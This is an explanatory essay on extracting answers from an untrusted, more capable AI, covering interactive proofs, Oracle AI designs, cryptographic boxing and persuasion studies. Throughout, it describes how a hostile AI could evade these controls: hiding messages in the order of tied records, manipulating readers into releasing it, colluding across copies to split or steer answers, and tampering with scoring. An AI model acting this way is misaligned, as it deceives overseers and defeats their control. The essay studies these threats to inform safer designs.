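# Getting Useful Answers from an Untrusted, More Capable AI

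## The problem of a weak questioner and a strong, untrusted answerer

AI safety and theoretical computer science share the problem of getting useful answers from an AI that nobody has reason to trust. The AI can write programs, proofs or plans that the person questioning it could not write and, in many cases, could not fully check. An AI is untrusted when its users either do not know its aims or assume they are hostile. Researchers have proposed several ways to use such an AI, including limiting what it can say, demanding proofs that a simple program can check, and having a second system look for faults in its answers.

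For example, an engineer at a payments company might ask an untrusted system for a program that sorts payment records. Given any list of dated records, the program must return exactly the same records with the earliest first. Most engineers could write this program themselves, but it stands in for larger programs that they could not write, because it is easier to see how an answer can do harm in a small case.

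### Three kinds of harm

The system can give a false answer. For example, it might say a sorting program is correct when the program works on every list the engineer tries but silently drops a record in some rare case. Testing gives little protection against a deliberate fault. If the program fails only when a payment reference equals one particular 64-bit number, a randomly chosen reference has a one in 2⁶⁴ chance of triggering the fault, or about one in 18 billion billion.

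The system can also choose among correct answers based on their side effects. The requirement leaves open how to order two records with the same date, so a program can use their order to encode a message. Each tied pair can appear in one of two orders, so 256 tied pairs can carry a 256-bit encryption key to anyone who later sees the list. A cruder program would sort the list and also send a copy to an outside address. Both programs meet the requirement on every input because it covers only the returned list.

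Finally, the system can influence whoever reads the answer. For example, the program might come with a note that makes a convincing case for giving it administrator access to the payments database. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out that even a perfectly confined AI could affect the world through its answers. They list social manipulation, feigned benevolence, blackmail, bribery, and answers that indirectly lead to the AI's release. The evidence they cite on how easily people give in is thin. It comes from informal games in which one player plays the AI and tries to persuade a supervisor to release it. They report that the player in the AI role succeeded surprisingly often, but they give no figures.

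A perfect check of the requirement would stop the program that drops records, but it would let through the program that hides a key in the order of tied records, and it would not stop the engineer from believing the note.

### Verifier, prover and the two guarantees

In complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems take, the verifier is the weaker, trusted party that decides whether to accept an answer. It may be a person, a program or a smaller AI model. The prover is the stronger, untrusted party that tries to convince the verifier. In *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, Goldreich (2008) describes a "distrustful attitude" towards the prover as the basis of any proof system, since a verifier who trusted the prover would need no proof.

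*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) uses a case much like the engineer's. A powerful but inscrutable AI writes code, and a weaker, trusted AI, the verifier, must decide whether the code does what its description asks. The verifier could not have written the code, but it only has to answer yes or no to that one question.

A protocol is a fixed set of rules for what the two parties send each other and how the verifier decides. It needs two guarantees:

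- Completeness: if the claim is true, an honest prover can get the verifier to accept it, with probability at least 1 − c.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, the verifier rejects it with probability at least 1 − s, whatever the prover does.

Here c and s are the probabilities of error. Completeness concerns only the honest prover, which follows the rules, while soundness covers every possible prover, including one that knows the rules and has planned how to exploit them. No protocol can force a hostile system to cooperate, because the system can always send nonsense in support of a true claim. The verifier then loses a useful answer but accepts nothing false.

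Either guarantee is easy to get without the other. A verifier that rejects everything is perfectly sound because it never accepts a false claim, and one that accepts everything is perfectly complete, but both are useless. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore require that c + s be less than 1, which excludes any verifier that ignores the evidence. Such a verifier accepts with a fixed probability *a*, so it wrongly rejects true claims with probability 1 − *a* and wrongly accepts false ones with probability *a*, and these add up to 1.

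Under Goldreich's definition, a cheating prover may succeed with probability up to one half in a single run. This is acceptable because the verifier can reduce the error by repeating the whole exchange with fresh random choices and accepting only if every run succeeds. After *k* runs, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ, which is less than one in a million for twenty runs.

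### Certificates and the class NP

A weak verifier gains from a stronger, untrusted answerer only if checking an answer takes less work than finding it. This is true of some problems, such as factoring. Finding the factors of 8,051 by dividing by each prime in turn takes 23 divisions, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. The pair of factors is a certificate, meaning extra data that lets the verifier confirm an answer quickly.

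The gap between checking factors and finding them widens as the number grows. In September 2026, *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gave the two 135-digit prime factors of a 270-digit number, which Weis had factored with the AI model Claude. Multiplying them by the school method takes 135 × 135, or 18,225, single-digit multiplications, which a computer does in well under a second. Finding them by dividing by one prime after another, as with 8,051, would never finish in practice. Better methods exist, and *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the September result came from coordinating computing capacity, with no new algorithm. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, judged that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, was still out of reach of ordinary computers.

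Theorists define "quickly" as "in polynomial time." An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on inputs of length *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. When *n* is 100, an algorithm that takes *n*² steps takes 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps takes about 10³⁰. The multiplication method taught in school runs in polynomial time, but no published factoring method does on an ordinary computer. Shor's algorithm would factor in polynomial time on a large quantum computer, which nobody has built yet.

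NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a polynomial-length certificate that a verifier can check in polynomial time. One example is "Does 8,051 have a factor between 2 and 90?" Another, from Goldreich's (2025) popular account, also called *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, is "Do the following conditions have a solution in non-negative whole numbers?"

x + y + z = 2  
x − y ≥ 0  
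2y + z ≤ 2  
z ≤ 1

The values x = 1, y = 1, z = 0 show that the system has a solution, and anyone can check them by substitution. With 100 equations in 100 variables, finding a solution seems infeasible, but checking one is still fairly easy. Showing that such a system has no solution is harder, because no single choice of values can establish it. Similarly, the engineer needs only one badly sorted list to refute the claim that the program works on every list, but no single well-sorted list can prove it.

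The P versus NP question is whether finding an answer is really harder than checking one. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. Most theorists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has published a proof, and The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still described the question as unsolved at the end of November 2026. If P and NP were equal, and the algorithm for finding certificates were fast enough to use, a verifier could find its own certificates and would not need a stronger system for problems in NP.

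### Two meanings of "oracle"

"Oracle" means different things in AI and complexity theory. An Oracle AI is an AI confined to answering questions, and LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In complexity theory, an oracle is a function that an algorithm can query but not look inside, and theorists treat its answers as correct by definition. Goldreich's popular account, for example, compares a real exchange with an ideal one in which a "trusted oracle" vouches for the claim. The two meanings imply almost opposite levels of trust, so "black-box function" is a safer name for the theorists' object. A database or human judgment can serve as a black-box function in a protocol, but people make mistakes, and a theorem that treats their answers as correct does not remove those mistakes.

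### Assumptions on which protocols differ

Goldreich's primer gives the prover unlimited computing power and limits the verifier to polynomial time. Armstrong and O'Rourke likewise treat their AI as arbitrarily superintelligent, reasoning that a design that is safe in the hardest case is also safe in easier ones. That reasoning works for soundness but not for completeness, because the honest prover has to be able to carry out its part, and a protocol that only an infinitely powerful prover could follow is useless with real systems. Theorists therefore also look for doubly efficient protocols, in which verifying a claim is significantly easier than settling it unaided, and proving it is not much harder than settling it.

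Protocols also differ in what they assume the system wants. Soundness covers every strategy a prover might adopt, so it requires no such assumption, but safeguards that work through incentives do. Armstrong and O'Rourke start with an AI that gets its highest reward from escaping and will choose any available answer that lets it escape. Their remedies depend on the AI seeking a reward that its designers control. One remedy, restricting the AI to a short list of permitted answers, also requires the AI to care only about the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it could spread a harmful message over several answers that are each safe. Hammond and Adam-Day assume a milder conflict, in which the aims of prover and verifier do not fully coincide.

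An engineer who doubts one answer might ask another system, or another copy of the same one. Hammond and Adam-Day mention sending parts of the code, or of the prover's replies, to an independent prover over a separate channel. This helps only if the systems do not coordinate. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe how it can fail. If a question has 1,024 possible answers, each answer takes 10 bits to express, but the designers may be confident only that messages of up to 5 bits are safe. They could ask one AI for the first five bits and another for the last five, yet the combined 10-bit message may be dangerous. Preventing the two AIs from communicating may not be enough if they are copies of one model, since identical systems with similar inputs could settle on the same plan independently.

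The remaining assumption is that the verifier can write down what it wants. A specification is a formal statement of what an answer must satisfy. Goldreich deals only with self-contained claims, whose text contains all the information needed to verify them. The sorting requirement would qualify if stated formally, but it would omit the engineer's unwritten wish to keep the records private. Hammond and Adam-Day start from tasks described partly in ordinary language and partly through unstated knowledge of the world, and they assume that turning such a description into a formal specification is impractical or impossible. Their verifier learns from labelled examples instead. Its reliability then depends on whether the labels are right and whether later cases resemble the examples, which is a weaker guarantee than a theorem about every input.

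### Two lines of earlier work

One line of work, mainly concerned with an AI escaping or manipulating people, grew out of computer security. In the 1970s, researchers asked how to keep a program from leaking its users' data, and noticed that it could do so even through the bill for its service. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, Yampolskiy (2011) described a corresponding confinement problem for AI and proposed a protocol for more secure confinement. Yampolskiy hoped the protocol might delay the harm from superintelligent machines while people benefited from their answers. In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined methods of controlling an Oracle AI and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

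Complexity theorists began by studying how to detect false claims, and did not have AI in mind. In 1985 Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, and independently Babai, proposed proof systems in which a verifier makes random choices and exchanges messages with a prover. *Arthur-Merlin Games* calls the prover Merlin and the verifier Arthur, and credits Goldwasser and Sipser with showing in 1986 that the two systems have equal proving power. Theorists later established exactly how much such a verifier can check, a result written as IP = PSPACE. AI researchers then took up the idea. Irving and colleagues proposed debate between two AI systems in 2018, and in 2021 Anil and colleagues used neural networks as prover and verifier, though only with small models and problems. Hammond and Adam-Day, who extended that work to language models checking code, still saw a gap in 2024 between the theory of these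 methods and their practical implementation.

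## Limiting what the system can say and what it can gain

A system that can say very little has few ways to do harm. Yampolskiy's confinement protocol applied this idea by allowing only "safe questions", which a person could answer without the AI's help. For example, a scientist might ask the AI which of two candidate cures for cancer to try first, when both seem equally likely to work and each would take about three years to develop and test.

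Yampolskiy considered this question safe because each answer is equally likely to be right and because a person could answer it without the AI, which only saves time. The answer also fits in one bit, which makes it hard to hide another message in it. A group of experts would review each question beforehand, and only simple programs with no power to release the AI would communicate with it.

Suppose exactly one of the two cures works. Trying them in random order takes either three or six years to produce a cure, with an average of 4.5. An honest system that knows the answer cuts this to three years, while a hostile one that names the wrong cure raises it to six. Yampolskiy compares the AI to a very lucky guesser on a multiple-choice test, but an untrusted system could also choose the wrong answer on purpose. The criteria ensure only that the scientist waits no longer than the six years already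 risked by trying the cures in random order.

Few useful questions meet these criteria. The engineer's request for a program that nobody at the company could write is not a safe question. Two answers that are equally likely to be right may also have different side effects, for instance if one cure has to be made in a factory that the AI can influence. The bits also accumulate across questions, since a hundred yes-or-no answers carry a hundred bits.

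### A fixed list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth Oracle AI drops the requirement that a person could find the answer. The designers write a list of *m* permitted answers, leave out any that might lead to the system's release, and let the system choose one. A choice among *m* answers carries at most log₂(*m*) bits, which is 1 bit for yes or no and 5 bits for 32 answers. If the system can stay silent, silence counts as an answer. For general messages, the designers would estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. Armstrong and O'Rourke do not explain how to make that estimate.

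The limit on bits holds whatever the system's goals are, but it does not limit the harm that one bit can do. If the engineer asks "Is it safe to connect this program to the payments database?", a false "yes" needs only one bit. For each question, the designers therefore have to check that they could tolerate the consequences of every answer on the list.

The system also needs an incentive to choose well. Suppose the list names 32 companies and the question is which one's shares will do best next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest the reward (*m* − *r*)/(*m* − 1), where *m* is the number of companies and *r* is the chosen company's rank at the end of the week. The best company then earns a reward of 1, the second-best 30/31 and the worst 0.

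Two 5-bit messages that are each safe alone can combine into a dangerous 10-bit one. For example, a question's 1,024 possible answers can be arranged in a grid of 32 rows and 32 columns, with one system naming the row and the other the column. Each message alone is harmless because it leaves 32 answers open, but together they identify a single answer, and nobody has checked that all 1,024 are safe. If one answer contains firewall settings that would let both systems out, the systems can convey it by naming its row and column.

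Splitting the question is safe if the designers can check the first half of the answer before they ask for the second. For example, an engineer is looking for one faulty file among 1,024, stored in 32 folders of 32 files each. The first system names a folder. The engineer runs tests to confirm that the fault is there, gives the system its reward and shuts it down before asking a second system to name the file. Neither system can contribute half of a dangerous message without failing its own test, unless that half happens to be the correct answer. If the engineer can test only the complete answer, the systems can still collude.

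A single system could likewise combine its own answers unless it cares only about the reward for the current question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, escape earns 100, and escaping takes a message spread over two answers. A system that adds up its rewards sends the message, because two correct answers would earn only 2. If the system cares only about its next reward, it gives a correct answer for 1, since the first half of the message earns nothing.

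Finally, people act on these answers, which can change the result. If the system names a company, investors may buy that company's shares and push up the price. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer would be the same if the system had said nothing.

### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Their second design, the counterfactual Oracle AI, allows answers of any length and tries to remove the system's reason to manipulate its readers. Shutting the system down before anyone reads its answer would do this, because nothing that happened afterwards could earn it a reward. But then it would have no reason to give a useful answer either. Armstrong and O'Rourke solve this by occasionally hiding an answer from everyone and scoring it:

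1. The designers ask about a quantity F that a program can measure later, such as a company's profit next quarter.
2. The system gives a forecast, o, which nobody reads yet.
3. A random device decides whether an erasure event, E, happens. The probability is small, say 1%.
4. If E does not happen, the system gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the forecast.
5. If E happens, nobody ever reads the forecast. An automatic scorer waits for the company's results, compares them with the forecast and pays the reward.

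The reward is therefore

R = I_E × S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if E happens and 0 otherwise, and S is the rule that scores the forecast. A message that persuades its readers to release the system earns nothing, because people read only the answers for which the reward is already fixed at zero.

S must be a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, a forecaster gets the highest expected score by reporting the expected value of F, meaning the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. One proper scoring rule is −(F − o)², the squared error with a minus sign. Suppose the profit will be either 4 or 8, with equal probability. A forecast of 6 is wrong by 2 either way and scores −4. A forecast of 8 scores 0 half the time and −16 the other half, or −8 on average. In general, writing 𝔼 for expected value,

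𝔼[−(F − o)²] = −Var(F) − (𝔼[F] − o)².

The variance, Var(F), measures how widely the outcomes spread around their average. If the forecast cannot influence F, it affects only the last term, which is zero when o = 𝔼[F].

The system gets a reward only when the erasure event E happens, so its expected reward is the probability of E multiplied by its expected score given E. It cannot change the probability of E, so its best answer is o = 𝔼[F | E], the expected value of F given E. Nobody reads the forecast when E happens, so the forecast cannot influence the outcome it describes.

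In a comment on Armstrong's earlier post, *True answers from AI*, a reader imagines an Oracle AI with a good record that publicly forecasts the chance of nuclear war between Russia and the United States within six months. A forecast of either 0.1% or 80% might prove accurate, because the forecast could affect whether war breaks out. The reply is that the system forecasts as if nobody would ever read its answer.

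The post also applies the method to conditional questions, such as how much a company would earn if a new product were approved. The system gives the probability of approval and the expected earnings, counting earnings as zero if the product isn't approved. If these are 0.2 and 3, expected earnings given approval are 3 ÷ 0.2 = 15. The method has trouble with very unlikely events.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design by training a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the forecast, company number *i* earned 26 − *i*, so profits ranged from 25 down to 0. If people did read it, the profit changed to

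0.7x + 0.6o,

where x is the profit the company would otherwise have earned and o is the forecast. The network learned only from erasure events. Its error in those cases fell to zero, but its error on published forecasts did not.

For a company that would earn 6 if left undisturbed, the trained network forecasts 6, and publishing that forecast raises the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The forecast would be right if nobody read it, but it is 1.8 too low once people do. By the same formula, the typical error (root mean square) across all 26 companies is about 4.4. Users could correct for this if they knew how strongly investors react, but in practice they would have to estimate the strength of that reaction.

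A network trained on profits that follow published forecasts would instead learn to make self-fulfilling forecasts. Solving o = 0.7x + 0.6o gives o = 1.75x. For the company that would earn 6 without a forecast, the network would forecast 10.5, and the profit would then be 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The forecast is accurate, but publishing it raises the company's profit by 75%. The experiment illustrates this difference but does not test resistance to manipulation, because the network could only output a number and could not plan an escape.

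One erasure event can cover many questions, with the scores added together. But users have to do without any answer that is erased. If they ask a second Oracle AI the same question, the first may anticipate this and forecast a world in which people read the second one's answer, which brings back the problem of self-fulfilling forecasts.

### Limits of the two designs

The counterfactual design works only for questions that a program can score later. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example "Will this medical treatment work?" The answer is useful only if people test the treatment whenever an erasure event hides the forecast from them. The low-bandwidth design can also use human judgment of the result, but the reward is only as good as that judgment. Learning from erasure events is also slow. If 1% of answers are erased, collecting 1,000 scores takes about 100,000 questions.

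The scoring must also resist tampering. People do not read an erased answer, but the scoring program does. An answer that exploits a bug in that program could get a high score without being accurate. The system might also falsify the data used for scoring. The random device needs protection too, because an erased answer gets at most zero under the squared-error rule, so a system that could influence the device would have a reason to prevent erasure.

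The most doubtful assumption is that the system pursues reward at all. Training with rewards reinforces behaviour that earned them, but the resulting model can have other aims. If it seeks access to the payments database for some other reason, the counterfactual design lets it manipulate people through the 99 answers in 100 that they read, without losing any reward. A fixed list still limits such a system to log₂(*m*) bits per answer, but no longer prevents it from spreading a message over several answers.

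Both designs also assume that the system can affect the world only through its answers. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) argues that isolating a powerful AI is unlikely to work, and cites a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether running it will harm people. Someone could write a program that finishes some calculation and then does harm. Predicting the harm would mean predicting whether the calculation ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that. The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues is about arbitrary programs, so it does not rule out containing one particular system. In practice, isolation failed in tests that Anthropic disclosed in 2026.

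### How far text alone moves readers

The value of these restrictions depends on how easily a capable system could sway its readers through text. Armstrong and O'Rourke cite the AI-box games, informal games that the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky began in 2002. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* summarises the rules. The AI player and a gatekeeper exchange text messages for two hours. The AI player wins if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily types a phrase that releases the AI. The AI player may not use real bribes or threats, or trick the gatekeeper into typing the phrase.

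In *Shut up and do the impossible*, Yudkowsky describes winning a $20 bet against someone who could not imagine anything even a superhuman AI could say to get out. *AI-Box Experiment*, an amateur history of the games, reports that Yudkowsky played the AI five times, winning the first three and losing the last two. Later challengers offered up to $5,000.

Some people who were sure they would refuse gave in, but these results are weak evidence of how often this would happen. Even if the five games had been a random sample, three wins would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The players were volunteers, and the rules kept the conversations secret by default, so outsiders cannot see what persuaded the gatekeepers. A commenter on *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, an account of a game that the AI player lost, points out that a real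 gatekeeper could think overnight and consult other people. But the AI player was only human and had only two hours.

Larger experiments have measured persuasion directly, mostly on political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom who talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Models instructed to persuade moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points.

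The same experiments compared conversations with single messages, which are closer to the answers of an Oracle AI. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. Single messages were therefore about two-thirds as persuasive as conversations, so forbidding follow-up questions would leave most of the persuasive effect.

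Writing quickly and at length seems to matter more. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who included four world champions and had prepared for about eight hours. The AI averaged 294 words per reply, and the debaters averaged 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had since been coached and who moved opinions by 9.7 points.

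This limit reduced the number of checkable claims the AI made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that the other party had lied or made things up barely correlated with the share of false claims (0.05). Limiting the length of free text therefore reduces persuasion, but a reader of short replies can still be misled. The experiments did not test anything as restrictive as a choice from 32 fixed answers.

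Most of the change in opinion was temporary. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Even temporary persuasion could do harm, though, if it lasted long enough for someone to grant an AI access to a database.

For that kind of decision, experiments on what people do are more relevant than those on what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people in the United Kingdom. After a short conversation with an AI, participants could sign a real petition with their name and email address. The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

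The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Instructing the AI to supply facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it produced the smallest increase in signatures of the eight strategies in the second study, at 16.2 points. A strategy that let the AI combine all the techniques produced the largest, at 23.7 points. Limiting the length of the AI's responses, which leaves room for fewer facts, may therefore do less to prevent harmful actions than the opinion experiments suggest.

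People give up very little by signing a petition, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. The researchers also note that paying participants may have made them more attentive than people would be elsewhere. An engineer guarding a payments database would have more to lose and would probably have instructions to refuse. But the engineer might talk to the same system every day for months, while the conversations in these studies lasted about seven minutes.

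## Sealing the system and removing its choice among correct answers

A system cannot sway people if its words never reach them. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano started from this idea in two proposals he posted on the forum LessWrong. *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (Christiano, 2010) describes how to run a dangerous program so that nothing about it leaks from the computer. *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (Christiano, 2010) describes how to get a correct answer from such a program without letting it choose which correct answer people see.

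### The cryptographic box

An isolated computer still gives off heat and radio waves, and a very capable program might use them to send signals. Christiano proposes running the AI under fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer run a program on encrypted data without decrypting it.

A toy version works on single digits. To encrypt a digit, its owner adds a secret key digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. With keys 5 and 9, the digits 3 and 4 become 8 and 3. A stranger who knows neither key can still add 8 and 3 and keep the last digit, 1. The owner then subtracts 4, the last digit of the keys' sum, and gets −3. Because the result is negative, the owner adds 10 and gets 7, the sum of 3 and 4, which the stranger helped compute without seeing either digit.

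The toy example handles only addition. A fully homomorphic scheme can both add and multiply encrypted bits, which is enough to build any computation with a fixed number of steps. In the version Christiano uses, anyone with a public key can encrypt data and compute on it, but only someone with the secret key can decrypt the result. Craig Gentry published the first fully homomorphic scheme in 2009. Its security depends on the assumption that no efficient algorithm solves a certain problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

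The box works as follows:

1. The designers create both keys and keep the secret key away from the computer that will run the AI.
2. They encrypt the AI's code and all the data it may use.
3. The computer runs the encrypted AI for a fixed time. The AI's output comes out encrypted too.
4. The designers delete the AI. The computer then runs a test on the encrypted output, again without decrypting it, which produces one encrypted bit: 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
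5. The designers decrypt that bit. If it is 0, they throw the output away unread. If it is 1, they decrypt the output.

Christiano originally wanted the output to be a second AI, and the test to confirm that this AI was "friendly", meaning that it would act in humanity's interest. If it passed, the computer would run it while it was still encrypted, and the designers would decrypt only its message.

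The argument for safety is a proof by contradiction. Suppose the computer gives off a radio signal when it runs the dangerous AI, but not when it runs a harmless program of the same length. Someone with a radio receiver could then tell which program the encrypted data contains. If the encryption is secure, that is infeasible by definition, so running the AI has no effect that anyone could feasibly detect.

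This covers only the steps that do not use the secret key, which excludes decrypting the final bit. Christiano warns that a computer working with the key may leak traces of it as radiation. A sufficiently capable AI with enough sensor data might recover the key from those traces. Christiano suggests doing the steps that use the key on a quantum computer, or destroying the key so that anyone who wants it must reassemble the pieces.

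### The test is the hard part

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the test. He argued that the box would be worth building only if people could not build a friendly AI themselves but could prove that one designed by a hostile superintelligence was friendly. He thought this combination very unlikely. The proof methods he had in mind start from a program written by well-meaning people and show that it keeps their intentions as it modifies itself. Checking a finished AI handed over by an enemy would take much stronger methods.

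Christiano replied that people would probably be able to build a hostile AI before a friendly one, so they might end up in this position. The hostile AI could also write the proof, and writing a proof is usually much harder than checking it. People would then need only a formal language for stating what "friendly" means. But Christiano conceded that stating this might be as hard as the original problem, and he later added a note to the post saying that certifying friendliness is probably incredibly difficult.

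Yudkowsky's objection seems right about friendliness, which nobody has formally defined, but it does not apply to every use of the box. Christiano's note proposes asking for answers that a program can check, ideally to problems with only one correct answer. If a problem has several, the system can exploit its choice among them, as the sorting program does when it hides a key in the order of tied records.

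### Choosing among correct answers

Like a choice from a fixed list, a choice among N correct answers can carry up to log₂ N bits. Suppose a proof has 1,000 places where either of two wordings would be valid. It then has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ valid versions, and picking one can convey 1,000 bits, enough for a message of about 125 characters. Christiano's example was a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, that also contained an encoded threat.

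The remedy is a filter that checks the system's answer and shows people only one bit, "yes" if the answer is valid and "no" otherwise. The filter accepts answers for a fixed period, such as ten minutes, and always reports when that period ends, so the system cannot signal through the timing of its answer.

One bit at a time is enough to recover a whole answer. Suppose a problem has three valid answers, 0110, 1011 and 11100. The users do not know them, and put a series of questions to fresh copies of the system, one question per copy:

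| Can you give a valid answer... | Filter | What the users conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1. of length 1? | No | |
| 2. of length 2? | No | |
| 3. of length 3? | No | |
| 4. of length 4? | Yes | The shortest answer has 4 bits, which excludes 11100 |
| 5. of length 4, starting with 0? | Yes | The first bit is 0, which excludes 1011 |
| 6. of length 4, starting with 00? | No | The answer starts with 01 |
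| 7. of length 4, starting with 010? | No | The answer starts with 011 |
| 8. of length 4, starting with 0110? | Yes | The answer is 0110 |

If every copy gives a valid answer whenever it can, the search always ends at the shortest answer the system can find, or the alphabetically first of these if there is a tie. The system's preference among the three answers makes no difference. The answer may still be harmful for other reasons. Christiano mentions that almost every cure for cancer might also wipe out humanity, in which case the first cure on the list probably would too.

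The search takes two questions per bit of the proof, one to find the proof's length and one to find the bit's value. Finding a proof a trillion bits long would take two trillion questions, or about 38 million years at ten minutes each.

Christiano also describes a much faster version. To find the length, the users first ask whether the system has a proof of at most half a trillion bits, then halve the remaining range with each further question. This takes about 40 questions, since 2⁴⁰ is about a trillion.

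They then add random constraints, each satisfied by half of all possible strings. One might require the first and third bits to be equal. Of the two 4-bit answers above, 1011 satisfies it and 0110 does not. If N answers are valid, about N/2ᵏ of them satisfy *k* such constraints, so ten constraints reduce 1,024 valid answers to about one. The users do not know N, so they ask another 40 or so questions to find the largest number of constraints that the system can still satisfy. The total is about 80 questions, which take just over 13 hours.

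Finally, the filter lets through a complete answer that satisfies all the constraints. This is safe only if exactly one such answer remains, because with two left the system could convey a bit by choosing between them. Christiano says a careful design makes the chance of more than one remaining negligible. The surviving answer is a random valid one, so if only one valid version in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ spells out a particular threat, the users will almost certainly never see it.

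### Why copies might work together

Because the filter checks every answer, a copy cannot obtain a false "yes", but it can obtain a false "no" by withholding an answer it has found. Christiano relied on incentives to prevent this, with users rewarding a copy that gets a "yes" and punishing one that gets a "no". For this to work, the system must care more about that reward than about anything it could gain by escaping later.

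Christiano later added to the post that the scheme "doesn't work at all" and credited comments by two forum members, Wei Dai and cousin_it. Yudkowsky had already raised a similar objection, that copies could settle on a joint plan without communicating.

Wei Dai added that a copy may commit itself, before reading its question, to a plan that is good for copies on average. At that point it doesn't know whether it will be one of the winners or one of the losers. Once it has read the question, it knows whether the plan requires it to accept punishment.

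The eight questions above show how much difference this can make. Suppose that 1011 contains a message that would persuade someone to release the system. Only the copy that gets question 5 has to make a sacrifice, by holding back 0110. The filter then reports "no", and the users conclude that the first bit is 1. The next three copies can truthfully answer that there is a valid answer starting with 10, but none starting with 100 or 1010. The search ends at 1011, which passes every check.

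Suppose a copy values its own reward at 1, punishment at 0 and the system's escape at V. A copy that has already read question 5 will make the sacrifice only if V is greater than 1. But the copies could instead settle on a policy beforehand, when each is equally likely to get any of the eight questions. If all of them are honest, three out of eight earn a reward, for an average of 0.375. If they follow the plan, only two do, for an average of 0.25, but the system also escapes, so the plan is better whenever V is greater than 0.125. In a search with two million questions, one extra punishment would lower the average reward by only 1/2,000,000, so even a slight interest in escaping could be enough.

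The copies would also need to know about one another and agree on which answer to aim for. The commenter cousin_it suggested that a system that considers a very wide range of possible worlds might work out from its own code that its makers run many AIs in boxes. Another commenter doubted that any real system could infer so much from so little. But a system asked for "a valid answer of length 4, starting with 0" can easily guess from the question that other copies are getting similar ones. The commenter jsteinhardt pointed out that the copies could then agree on an answer by settling on an obvious choice, such as the alphabetically first proof that contains a harmful message.

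Wei Dai's argument does not show that copies will always conspire. Another commenter, jimrandomh, noted that if each copy cares more about avoiding punishment than about any other outcome, none will sacrifice itself, because the others have nothing to offer it. In the example, V is then zero. The argument also requires a copy to keep its commitment after reading an unlucky question, and a system that considers only the consequences of its present choice would not do that.

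But jimrandomh doubted that a real system's preferences would meet the conditions Christiano's scheme requires. For instance, an escaped system might be able to undo the punishment, which would give each copy a selfish reason to help it escape. The scheme therefore fails as a safeguard against a system whose aims are unknown. If the users knew that the system's aims met these conditions, they could trust it much further to begin with. The forum member Vladimir Nesov made the related point that copies that reason alike are in effect making a single decision, so splitting a question among them does not produce independent answers.

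### Requiring proof of every "no"

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* (2022) repairs the search by requiring the system to prove a "no" as well as a "yes". A "yes" is easy to prove because the valid answer is itself the proof. A "no" means that no valid answer of a certain kind exists, and claims of this form belong to the class coNP. They can be established with an interactive proof, in which a verifier gives the prover randomly chosen challenges.

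With this change, the copy that gets question 5 can no longer steer the search to 1011. It would have to prove that no valid 4-bit answer starts with 0, which is false because 0110 exists. Soundness keeps its chance of success small, regardless of its goals or how well it coordinates with other copies. The users can also replace the search with a single request for an answer and a proof that it is the alphabetically first of the shortest valid answers. Only one answer can meet that description, in this case 0110.

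The repaired version is much harder for an honest system, which must prove that no shorter answer exists rather than just give the shortest one it can find, as in Christiano's search. When a commenter suggested something similar in 2010, Christiano replied that a group clever enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis probably still couldn't show that their proof was the shortest. There are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits, and a system with no better method would have to rule them out one by one. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* leaves open how much extra work the proofs would take. For problems without a convenient structure, producing such proofs may be beyond any real system.

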